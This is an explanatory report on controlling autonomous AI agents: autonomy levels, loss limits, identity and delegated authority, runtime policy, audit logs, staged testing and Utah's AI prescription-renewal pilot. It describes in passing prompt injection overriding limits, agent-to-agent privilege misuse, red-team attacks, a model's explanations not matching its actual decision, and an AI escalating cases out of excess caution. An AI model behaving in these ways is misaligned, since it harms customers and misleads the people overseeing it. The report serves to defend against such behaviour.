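The five human roles in the Mills Review (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) match, in order, levels 1 to 5 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Feng, McDonald and Zhang define each level by what the user does, and autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They treat autonomy as a choice separate from capability, and show this by keeping the model, tools and request the same while changing only the user's part. At level 5 the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

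Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. They expect the risks of level 5 to outweigh its benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for closed test environments and for tasks where human intervention demonstrably makes results worse. They reached these judgements by reasoning, without trial data. Besides careless approval, they see another weakness in level 4, which is that an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The bank can avoid this by setting the approval points itself, for example by requiring approval for every claim above £100.

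Level numbers mean little without the name of the scale. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt Feng and colleagues' five levels for regulated work but let the level 5 observer intervene. IMDA also draws on Feng and colleagues but uses four levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale that puts "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3, the reverse of Feng's order. In that scale, the consultant is the AI, not the person. A bank's policy is safer if it describes what the person must do and by when.

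Besides an agent's autonomy, a firm also sets which actions its tools and permissions allow. IMDA calls these the agent's "action-space". Safin and Balta call this agency and give it five levels, from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access and easily reversed changes, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. A firm can set autonomy and agency separately, but Safin and Balta argue that an agent needs narrower powers when fewer people are correcting its errors. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run nearly alone because it cannot alter official records. An agent that updates those records can be acceptable if an official triggers each step. High autonomy combined with high agency is the hardest to justify. Safin and Balta sketch this trade-off as curves without measuring it, so a bank can use their scheme to compare designs but not to find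 the acceptable limit.

They also observe that who approves an action doesn't affect whether it can be reversed. A payment is no easier to recover because a clerk signed it. Actions are easier to reverse with a technique they call write staging, in which the agent creates a pending entry that staff can still amend or cancel. If the bank held the refund agent's payments for an hour before release, it could cancel the most recent ones after discovering a fault, and the customer would still have her money well within the legal deadline.

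The refund agent is close to the hardest combination on these scales because it makes payments without anyone approving them. However, the scale of agency puts a £100 refund and a £1 million transfer at the same level. To tell them apart, the bank has to work out how much money it could lose.

### The greatest loss before a stop

A rough upper limit comes from multiplying three numbers:

*greatest loss before a stop = payment cap × payments per hour × hours until stopped*

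Suppose the refund team asks to raise the cap from £100 to £200. The agent can make up to 300 payments an hour, and the bank would take two hours to stop a faulty one. If every payment in that time were wrong, the bank would lose £200 × 300 × 2 = £120,000. Stopping the agent within ten minutes would cut the loss to £10,000. Keeping the £100 cap and the two-hour stop would cut it only to £60,000, so the bank gains more from a faster stop than from a lower cap. If nobody looked at the payments for 60 hours over a weekend, the loss at the £200 cap could reach £3.6 million.

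The result is an upper limit only if all three numbers are upper limits too. If 300 payments an hour is simply the usual volume, an agent stuck in a loop might make thousands, so software outside the agent has to enforce the rate as well as the cap. The time until a stop is counted from the first wrong payment and includes noticing the problem, finding someone with the authority to act, and waiting for the stop to take effect. If every payment were held for an hour and the agent were stopped after two, the payments from the second hour would still be pending, and the loss would fall from £120,000 to £60,000.

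The bank can also use the formula in reverse. If its board will accept a loss of £25,000, and the agent has a £200 cap per payment and makes 300 payments an hour, the bank must be able to stop it within 25 minutes. If the bank can't do that at night, it can lower the cap or the hourly rate during those hours, or have clerks approve the payments.

The formula counts only money that goes out. An agent that refused every valid claim for two hours would score zero, yet it could turn away 600 customers, some of whom might then miss a rent payment. Compensating them later would not fully repair the harm, and compensation cannot undo a leak of card records or, at a health insurer, a delay in urgent treatment. The bank should therefore set separate limits on refusals and on data access, and might have a clerk confirm every refusal until the bank has good evidence about them.

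The formula also doesn't capture slow failures well. An agent that wrongly pays 2% of claims makes six bad payments an hour, which cost £1,200 at £200 each. After 100 working hours, it has lost as much as a complete failure would lose in two hours, and a monitor looking for sudden changes may never have raised an alarm.

Finally, the formula assumes that each agent fails alone. If five of the bank's agents run on the same supplier's model, one bad update could affect them all, and staff who planned to stop one agent in ten minutes would have to stop five. IMDA also warns of mistakes that grow as they pass from step to step, such as an invented inventory figure that leads other systems to reorder far too much. The bank should add up the losses of agents that share a model, a data source or a team of overseers, and compare the total with what it can bear.

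### How tiering goes wrong

Averaging risk scores can hide a catastrophic factor. Suppose a firm scores twelve factors from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and takes the mean. An agent that scores 3 for irreversible actions and 1 for everything else averages about 1.17. If the medium tier starts at 1.5, that agent counts as low-risk. An agent would need three factors scored 3, with the rest at 1, to reach the medium tier.

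Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score twelve dimensions in this way but put an agent in the high tier if it has any 3 or full autonomy. They use the average only to separate low from medium, and under their published rules it never changes the result, because scores are whole numbers and an agent without a 3 is medium if it has at least one 2 and low if it has only 1s. Their approach has the opposite weakness to averaging. The refund agent gets a 3 for its power to execute transactions whether its cap is £1 or £1 million, so most agents that handle money would end up in the high tier. A bank using the scheme would still need something like the loss formula to decide which of them deserve the most attention.

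*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes fixed rules, rather than scores, for overseeing AI agents that write code in regulated firms. The rules check in turn for regulatory impact, closeness to customers, reversibility and data sensitivity, and send uncertain cases to the strictest tier. But the check for uncertainty comes after the rule that puts customer-facing code in the middle tier, so such code goes there even if nobody is sure whether it also affects a function such as credit approval. A bank that borrows the method should check for uncertainty first. Kang estimates that graduated oversight would preserve 84–97% of coding speed, but the estimate comes from modelling, not from a firm that tried it.

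A team can also get a lower tier by splitting one use into several. Suppose one agent in the refund process reads the customer's message, another gathers transactions, a third recommends a decision, and a plain script pays whatever the third recommends. Each agent looks harmless because it can't pay, and the script may go unreviewed because it isn't AI, but together they do what the original agent did. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier of any member, which doesn't help when every member rates low and the script is left out. The bank has to rate the whole path from the customer's message to the payment. Dividing work among narrow agents can still be good design, and IMDA recommends it over using one agent that can do everything, but the division should not change the tier. A fraudster can also split a false £900 claim into nine claims of £100, so the agent needs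 a limit per customer as well.

Permissions also tend to grow after approval. Suppose that over a year the bank raises the refund agent's cap by 50%, then its hourly rate by 50%, and then extends its hours into a period when stopping it takes 50% longer. Together, these modest-looking changes raise the greatest possible loss to nearly 3.4 times the approved figure (1.5³). The OCC framework suggests reassessing after a material change, and Liu and colleagues advise it whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. The bank can more easily judge whether a change is material if it compares the new loss figure with the one it originally approved, instead of with last month's. It should also reassess whenever the agent gains a power that the figure does not capture, such as permission to change an address.

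Kang makes it harder to move a task to a looser tier than to a stricter one. An expansion of scope, a security incident or an anomaly moves the task to a stricter tier at once. Loosening requires at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the second line. The principle is sound, but 20 is a small number. A process that failed one time in ten would still produce 20 clean results in a row about 12% of the time.

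## Giving the agent an identity, limited permissions and a record

If the £100 ceiling exists only in the model's instructions, the bank cannot be sure the model will follow it. The model may misapply it, or a customer's message may contain instructions that override it, an attack called prompt injection. A firm makes a limit reliable by enforcing it in ordinary software between the model and the systems it acts on. That software must be able to identify which agent is making a request and on whose authority.

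### One refund through the controls

Suppose the refund agent in our example starts work on the claim from the customer whose hotel charged her £84 twice. The bank's identity service first authenticates the agent, which means confirming that the program making requests is the refund agent. A person authenticates with a password or a fingerprint, while a program can sign a message with a secret cryptographic key, and other systems can check the signature without holding the key.

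Once authentication has established who is asking, authorisation determines what they may do. An agent's authority comes from a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Here the principal is the bank's head of refunds, who may approve refunds and has delegated part of that power to the agent. The customer cannot give the agent authority to pay, because she cannot approve her own refund, but her claim determines whose records the agent may open. The bank's software issues the agent a token, which is a signed digital pass. The token might record that the refund agent, acting for the head of refunds on this claim, may read this customer's card transactions and return up to £100 to her card within the next ten minutes.

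The token's access is limited because of least privilege, the principle that a user or program should get only the access its task needs. A thief who copied this token could access one claim for ten minutes.

When the agent calls the payment tool, a policy check intercepts the call. The check verifies the token, compares £84 with the ceiling and looks for a rule that allows the payment. It reads only the structured fields of the call, so persuasive prose from the model has no effect on it. If the call passes, the payment software moves the money and writes an entry in a log that the agent cannot edit.

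### What NIST proposes

Many firms skip these steps when they first deploy agents, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidelines many firms follow. Employees share their own passwords with agents, so the logs don't show whether the employee or the agent acted. Developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who holds them, then leave the keys in configuration files. Broad access is also more dangerous with agents, because they try many routes to a goal and may use tools or data nobody expected them to.

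The post draws on public comments about a draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project would cover identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users who delegate to them, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. The paper lists six standards for possible use.

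| Standard | What it does | A possible use for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Gives models a common way to find and use tools and data | Connecting to the transaction search |
| OAuth 2.0/2.1 | Issues tokens that grant limited access | Permitting refunds up to £100 on one claim |
| OpenID Connect | Adds authentication to OAuth | Identifying the clerk who approves a larger claim |
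| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Gives running programs cryptographic identities | Proving that the caller is the refund agent |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Removing the agent's accounts when the bank retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from attributes of users and data | Opening only the records that belong to a live claim |

Booth and colleagues mostly raise questions rather than answer them. They ask how a firm can apply least privilege when it cannot fully predict which actions an agent will need, how to tie an agent's action to a person's approval, and how to make logs tamper-proof. They limit the first phase to agents inside an enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. A bank whose customers send their own AI agents to file claims would therefore get little help from the paper.

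*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. In September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published a second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples built in NIST's laboratories. Until the guide appears, banks have to combine the standards themselves.

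*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that adapting existing standards won't be enough. It says agents need a purpose-built system because current protocols grant permissions too coarsely and assume a single actor. NIST agrees that the standards must evolve but would build on them. That approach is better for one agent inside one bank, since short-lived, narrow tokens already exist and would replace shared passwords and permanent keys. The case for a new system is stronger once agents start calling other agents.

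### When one agent calls another

Suppose agent A, the refund agent, cannot tell whether the hotel will release one of the two charges, so it asks agent B, which works for the bank's card disputes team. B is allowed to read any customer's card records and reverse charges of up to £5,000.

If A passes its own token to B, B can issue refunds, and the payment log will attribute them to A. If B instead relies on its own permissions, A can use B to do things the bank never allowed A to do. A fraudster's message might lead A to request a £3,000 reversal, and B would carry it out with valid credentials. Each system would have worked as configured, although nobody with authority over this claim had approved that amount. A safer design gives B a new token that only lets it read these two transactions and that identifies the head of refunds, A and B.

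OAuth token exchange can already identify both an agent and the user it acts for. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the agent presents its own credential with the user's token and receives a new token that lists the two separately. However, the paper found no production-ready standard that lets every system along a longer delegation chain verify the authority back to the original person.

Listing the parties also does not limit them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a token can record a delegation chain (the sequence of grants from a person to an agent and on to others) without reducing the authority at each step. With token exchange, a program can even receive wider permissions than the intermediary before it held, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). That paper proposes a strict condition. If *Kᵢ* is the set of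 permissions at step *i*, the system should refuse any grant that breaks

*Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ*

so that B can never receive a permission that A lacks. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a way to enforce this. Each agent signs the grant it passes on, and the verifier checks every link back to the bank's own key each time, including whether anyone has revoked a link. If the head of refunds withdraws A's authority, the token that A gave B stops working too. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a limit on length, where 0 forbids an agent to delegate further and 1 allows one more hop.

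An experiment published in November suggests that these protections are not automatic. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested a fixed chain of agents using A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. When the test widened the scope of a grant, nothing in the workflow enforced the narrower limit. The agents' evidence of authority also relied on codes made with a shared secret key. Anyone who can check such a code can also make one, so the last agent in the chain cannot tell whether it came from the originator or an intermediary.

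Narrowing works well when permissions are easy to compare. A £50 limit is narrower than a £100 limit, but it is much less clear whether "resolve the dispute" is narrower than "contact the hotel". Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email without forbidding it to email confidential documents to an outsider. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that recent proposals agree on keeping the chain, narrowing it at each hop, tying authority to a task and producing audit evidence, but calls this a shared intuition among a few early sources. Nobody has settled how to describe a task precisely enough for software to enforce and clearly enough for a user to understand. Until someone does, the bank can keep its chains short and let B answer questions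 for A but not move money for it.

### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

Even when an agent has a valid token, the bank still has to decide whether to allow each action. In May, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), the guidance recommends evaluating policy at every call instead of once at start-up. Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual rule languages are too limited for this because they can allow or deny an action but cannot express what must happen afterwards.

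The AgenticRei prototype uses four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, duties that arise from a permitted action, and waivers that release an agent from a duty. Other rules set which rule has priority in a conflict. The software intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A rule engine outside the model then permits the action, with any duties attached, or blocks it. The software also blocks the action if the engine fails, times out or finds no matching rule.

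The engine can also use data categories to work out what a rule covers. If a hospital forbids an agent to read protected health information, and its data model puts genetic test results in that category, the ban covers those results without a new rule. This saves work, but the ban will miss a health record that somebody has put in the wrong category.

In one example, a payments agent may make a high-value payment only if it presents an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy. Raising the approval threshold requires changing the policy, which leaves a trace. Joshi and colleagues designed this to stop permissions from growing unnoticed.

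The example also shows how hard such rules are to write. As printed, the policy permits payments only with treasury approval and denies whatever it does not permit, so it would block even routine small payments that lack approval. It also requires a currency transaction report for approved payments of any size, unless the counterparty is exempt, whereas US law requires that report for cash transactions above $10,000. The policy is only an illustration, but a bank's own rules could easily contain similar mistakes, and the engine would enforce them as written. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, and that their system lacks a tool for finding conflicts in advance.

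The researchers measured only the prototype's speed, not how many harmful actions it stops or how many legitimate ones it blocks. On a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, so checking 300 refunds would add less than three seconds of computing time. They simulated credential verification by matching the issuer's name, without checking signatures, and had not finished connecting the prototype to production agent systems.

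This design enforces duties less reliably than prohibitions. The software reliably records that a duty exists and raises an alert if the deadline passes, but it relies on the agent to carry out the duty. If the law requires the bank to notify a customer, the bank would do better to have ordinary software send the notice as part of the payment.

### Independent evidence before an irreversible act

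AgenticRei judges a call largely by how the agent describes it. If the agent labels a claim "duplicate charge" when the customer stayed two nights, the call may look proper. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) addresses this by requiring evidence from outside the agent. This follows the way institutions treat doctors and financial officers, who must produce independent evidence before a serious act, although nobody monitors their private reasoning.

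Under this design, the agent cannot carry out a high-risk action on its own. To make an £84 refund, for example, it first tells a central hub what it wants to do, and the hub replies with a random identifier and a list of the evidence needed. The agent then asks the card network to confirm that both charges have settled, and the bank's ledger to confirm that nobody has already refunded either one. Each source signs its answer, which includes the identifier and an expiry time. The agent passes the answers to the hub, which checks the signatures, makes sure that nothing is missing, expired or left over from another request, and applies a fixed rule. The hub then makes the payment itself or gives the agent a token for that one action. The agent cannot forge the evidence because it does not have the sources' signing keys.

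Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept, published the code and worked through two examples, deploying software and prescribing controlled drugs. He reported no measurements of speed, cost or errors prevented. In the prescribing example, separate sources confirm the patient's record, the absence of a dangerous drug interaction and a valid prescribing licence. The signed message about interactions contains the result and the identifier, but not the patient or the drug. Unless the source looks up the declared prescription itself, an agent could have one drug checked and then request another. A bank that adopts the design should include the amount, the card and both transaction references in the signed message.

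Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other weaknesses. A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true, so a compromised source can approve anything it has authority over. A short expiry time reduces the risk that the facts change between the check and the action, but doesn't remove it. Collecting several signatures also takes time, which makes the design poorly suited to large volumes of routine work.

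Attestation and run-time rules are compatible, and Salfeld-Nebgen recommends combining them. The bank could apply rules to every call and require signed evidence only for payments that are large or that it cannot recover. For an £84 refund, the payment software can provide most of the benefit with less work by querying the ledger itself before it pays, so the deciding fact never passes through the model. Signatures are more useful when the facts come from another organisation or an outsider will later need to verify them.

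### What an investigator needs from the record

Suppose the customer complains eight months later that the bank refused a valid claim. By then the supplier has updated the model and the bank has rewritten its refund policy. Running her message through the agent again would show what today's agent does, and even the original model might have given a different answer on a second run. An investigator therefore depends on what the bank saved at the time:

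- the agent's identity and the versions of its model, instructions and tools;
- the principal, and every grant of authority between that person and the agent that acted;
- everything the agent read, including her message and each tool's result, with the values and times;
- every action it attempted, including those that the policy check blocked;
- the rule that decided each attempt, the policy version, and any evidence or human approval, with what the approver saw;
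- the outcome, such as a payment reference, the message she received and any duty completed or missed.

AgenticRei's log covers part of this list. It saves the matching rule, the issuers of any credentials and a digital fingerprint of the policy then in force. However, it saves attributes' names but not their values, so an investigator might learn that the engine used an amount without learning that it was £84. Leaving out the values protects privacy but prevents anyone from repeating the decision. The bank could store the values separately under tighter access controls and keep only their fingerprint in the main log.

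The investigator also has to trust that nobody has altered the log. Salfeld-Nebgen's design links the entries, for instance by computing a fingerprint for each one from its own content and the fingerprint before it:

*hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)*

where *H* is a function that gives a completely different result if its input changes at all. Anyone who edits an old entry breaks every later link. An insider who controls the whole log could still recompute all the links, so the bank should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside party. Linking does nothing about events that the software never logged.

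The May guidance also tells operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning, along with its prompts, tool calls, memory and decisions, according to the trade publication TechInformed. That reasoning is worth keeping as a lead, but it cannot replace the rest of the record. A model produces its explanation in the same way as its other text, and nothing forces the explanation to match what determined the action. For example, the agent might write that it refused the claim because one charge was a temporary hold, while the saved reply from the card network shows that both had settled. An investigator with only the explanation would probably accept the refusal, but the reply shows that the agent had the right fact and still reached the wrong decision. The section on liability covers the legal question of how far such records count as proof in a dispute.

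### Permitted but wrong

Identity checks, limited permissions and logs mainly stop forbidden acts and do little to prevent bad judgement. An agent with a valid identity, a narrow token and a complete log can still wrongly refund a customer who stayed two nights. Joshi and colleagues compare their design to an operating system's access controls, which do not prevent someone from tricking a user into running a malicious program but do limit what that program can do. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could request a properly documented action for the wrong reason, or divide a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. The prescribing example has this weakness because its rule checks the interaction, the licence and the patient's age but not whether the patient needs the drug.

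The bank can still turn some questions of judgement into questions of fact. Deciding whether a claim is valid takes judgement, but the bank can confirm from a ledger or with the hotel whether both charges settled, whether they carry the same booking reference and whether the hotel has already returned the money. Each fact the bank adds to the check leaves the model less room for error. Questions that still need judgement, such as whether a guest's account of a cancelled second night is believable, require testing beforehand and human review or monitoring afterwards.

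Wrongful refusals are harder to catch this way because an agent that refuses a claim never calls the payment tool, so the check on payments never runs. The bank can partly fix this by requiring permission for refusals too. The software would hold back the refusal message until the ledger confirmed a specific ground for it, such as an earlier refund. If the software found no such ground, it would send the claim to a clerk.

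## Testing the agent and deciding when human approval can stop

The controls described so far keep the refund agent from paying £3,000 or opening the wrong customer's records. They do little to stop it from making bad decisions on claims it is allowed to decide, and the bank can only learn how often that happens by testing. Testing on old claims is harmless but less realistic than testing on live ones, where a mistake costs a customer money. A careful firm therefore releases an agent in stages and, at a gate after each one, decides whether the evidence is good enough to continue.

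### Six stages

In offline testing, the bank replays past claims in a copy of its systems where the payment tool moves no money. Testers should score what the agent did as well as what it wrote, because it can write a polite, accurate reply and still send the refund to the wrong card. They also need to check the original decisions, since the clerks who made them sometimes erred. They should run each claim several times. If the agent gets a borderline claim right nine times in ten, testers will miss the error 90% of the time with one run and 59% of the time with five.

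Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means trying to make the agent misbehave. Testers might hide instructions in a customer's message, forge a letter from a hotel or split a £900 claim into nine smaller ones. A percentage is a poor summary of the results, because if one attack in 500 works, a fraudster who finds it will keep using it.

In shadow running, the agent decides the same live claims as the clerks, but software discards any call it makes that would change something. The clerks decide without seeing the agent's answers, and a senior colleague examines the disagreements. This exposes the agent to scams and malformed records that the old data lacked. The firm cannot learn from this how customers would respond to the agent's questions, because only the clerks talk to customers.

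The agent's work then starts to count. At first a clerk approves every action, later the agent acts alone while clerks check a sample, and eventually the bank may rely on complaints, losses and occasional audits. For the invented refund agent, the gates might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence that opens the next gate | What should send the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Target accuracy on every type of claim, over repeated runs | A new model, policy or tool |
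| Adversarial tests | No known way to obtain a forbidden action | A new attack that works |
| Shadow running | An explanation for each disagreement, and no serious errors by the agent | Live claims unlike the tested ones |
| Full human approval | Enough cases without a serious error to meet a stated limit | A serious error, even if a clerk caught it |
| Sampled review | Errors and customer outcomes within limits over a long period | A serious error, or more small ones than chance explains |
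| Autonomy | None, as this is the last stage | The same, or a rise in complaints or losses |

Before it sees any results, the bank has to define what counts as a serious error, such as paying a stranger's card or refusing a refund that the law requires. It also has to keep its clerks available once sampling begins, because otherwise it cannot restore full approval on the day it finds a fault.

Averaging scores is as risky when deciding whether to release an agent as it is in tiering. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) scores agents from 0 to 100 on their behaviour in tests, the quality of their instructions and data, compliance, and the firm's control over them. The total is a geometric mean, which one weak score lowers slightly more than it would an ordinary average. An agent with three scores of 95 and a 40 for compliance gets 77 instead of 81. Bousetouane therefore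 adds hard blocks, so that a prohibited use, a breach of tool limits or missing evidence keeps the total below the release threshold whatever the other scores are. A bank could adopt these blocks without the score. Bousetouane reports that the score helped to predict failures on unseen tests in health care and finance, but the tests came from a tool made by a company he is affiliated with, and they do not show that the score predicts failures in live use.

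British firms can get help with the live stages from the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, which opened in 2025 for firms that have finished a proof of concept and want to try an AI system under real conditions. They work with the FCA on how to evaluate the system and what to measure, and they remain responsible for complying with the rules. A separate scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for firms that are still experimenting. Live testing would suit the refund bank, which needs advice on evidence more than a waiver from any rule. Taking part would not prove the agent safe, and the bank would still have to set its own gates.

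### How Utah's pilot works

Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah, which runs under the state waiver described earlier, is a well-documented example of staged release. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025, and the service went live in January 2026.

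A patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the label or bottle. The software matches the names and checks Surescripts, a national source of prescription records, to see whether a newer prescription has a different dose. The AI then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fits its guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account, puts the price at $4.

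The formulary, the list of drugs the system may renew, had 192 entries when the parties signed, including asthma inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The system may not start a patient on a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

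That last exclusion is not strict. The same memorandum gives kidney tests for the diabetes drug metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of results that can inform a renewal. The formulary contains metformin and five statins, along with levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose physicians adjust by blood test. The Office proposed extra safeguards for some of the riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, for instance, the system would have to ask about bleeding and send any positive answer to a physician. The state has since removed two drugs, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches).

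The signed agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement is a more reliable source on phase two than Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which describes the phase as a check on 10% of cases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, also describes clinicians reviewing phase-two prescriptions soon after they are issued.

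Doctronic must report every month on how many requests the system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and any complaints or harm it learns of. The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, such as the approval rate and the rate of agreement with physicians, but gives no target numbers, so readers can't tell what result would have kept the pilot in phase one.

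After about three months, the state had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside red team had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The Office responded that the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops are a good answer, since people have the most reason to cheat to get those drugs, but the point about typical users is weaker because red teams test what atypical users can do.

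### Patients, prescriptions or drug classes

Published accounts of Utah's 250-review threshold differ because the state changed the rule. The signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients in all, which is the figure in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the current rule, given in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the Office's approval. Dinsmore's figure of 250 renewals in each drug class matches this version. The Office's page describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, although the agreement says patients.

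The change made the requirement much stricter. Under the original rule, prior approval for blood thinners could have ended after physicians reviewed 250 patients on blood-pressure tablets, even if they had reviewed none on blood thinners. If the groups are the formulary's nine drug classes, physicians must now approve 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two.

### What 250 clean cases can show

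Suppose that physicians review 250 independent renewals and find no serious error. The true rate could still be well above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up. The standard calculation finds the error rate *p* at which a clean run of *n* cases would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*, which gives *p ≈ 3/n*

For 250 cases, *p* is about 1.2%, so the clean run is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. A single serious error among the 250 would raise the bound to about 1.9%, and reaching 0.1% would then take roughly 4,700 cases, with no further errors.

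Whether 1.2% is acceptable depends on the harm. If the refund agent wrongly paid 1.2% of £84 claims, the bank would lose an average of about £1 per claim, which it might accept for faster service, but the same rate of dangerous blood-thinner renewals would be indefensible.

A strict gate also holds back good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. An agent with a tenth of that error rate has about a 74% chance. A firm that wants to demonstrate a rate of 0.1% therefore needs an agent with a much lower error rate, or many more cases.

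The calculation also requires the cases to be independent and to resemble future ones. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI misunderstands a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's prescriptions wrong. In the extreme case where each patient's prescriptions succeed or fail together, 250 prescriptions from 100 patients count as only 100 independent cases, and the bound rises to about 3%. Counting prescriptions instead of patients therefore offset a little of the strictness added by the separate groups.

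The evidence also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Pavelle's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. Those renewals would come from the cases the AI now escalates, which are probably harder than the ones it approves. A clean record on the easier cases would be weak evidence that the AI can handle the harder ones, so after such a change, human approval should resume for every renewal of the affected drugs.

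### The first five months

In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the AI recommended it. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

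These percentages have different denominators, so it helps to convert them to 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought it appropriate | 193 |
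| AI escalated, and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

If renewals had not needed human approval first, the 22 that neither physician accepted would have gone to a pharmacy. Those renewals were not necessarily dangerous. Doctronic rated its early disagreements on a published scale of medical risk and placed none above "minor-to-moderate". The state says it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

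The 97% figure is biased upward because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could only raise the agreement rate. Second physicians would presumably have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved if they had reviewed those too. They also sided with the AI in only about two-thirds of the disputed cases. If the first physicians' doubts had been random, the second physicians should have agreed with the AI at the usual rate of about 91%, so many of those doubts probably had a real basis.

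Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without that number, readers cannot tell how precise the 91% agreement rate is or calculate a bound on serious errors. With 100 recommended renewals, the rate would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 95%. With 250, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 94%. The published percentages therefore cannot show that the system is ready to work without approval.

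### Why agreement is a weak measure of safety

A physician who agrees with the AI may share its mistake, because the reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. If the patient doesn't mention the ulcer, the AI recommends the renewal, the physician sees no sign of a problem in the record and agrees, and the case counts as a success. The Office acknowledges the underlying problem in its memorandum. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, while a full medical record might also contain the diagnosis, the test result or the hospital's decision to stop the drug.

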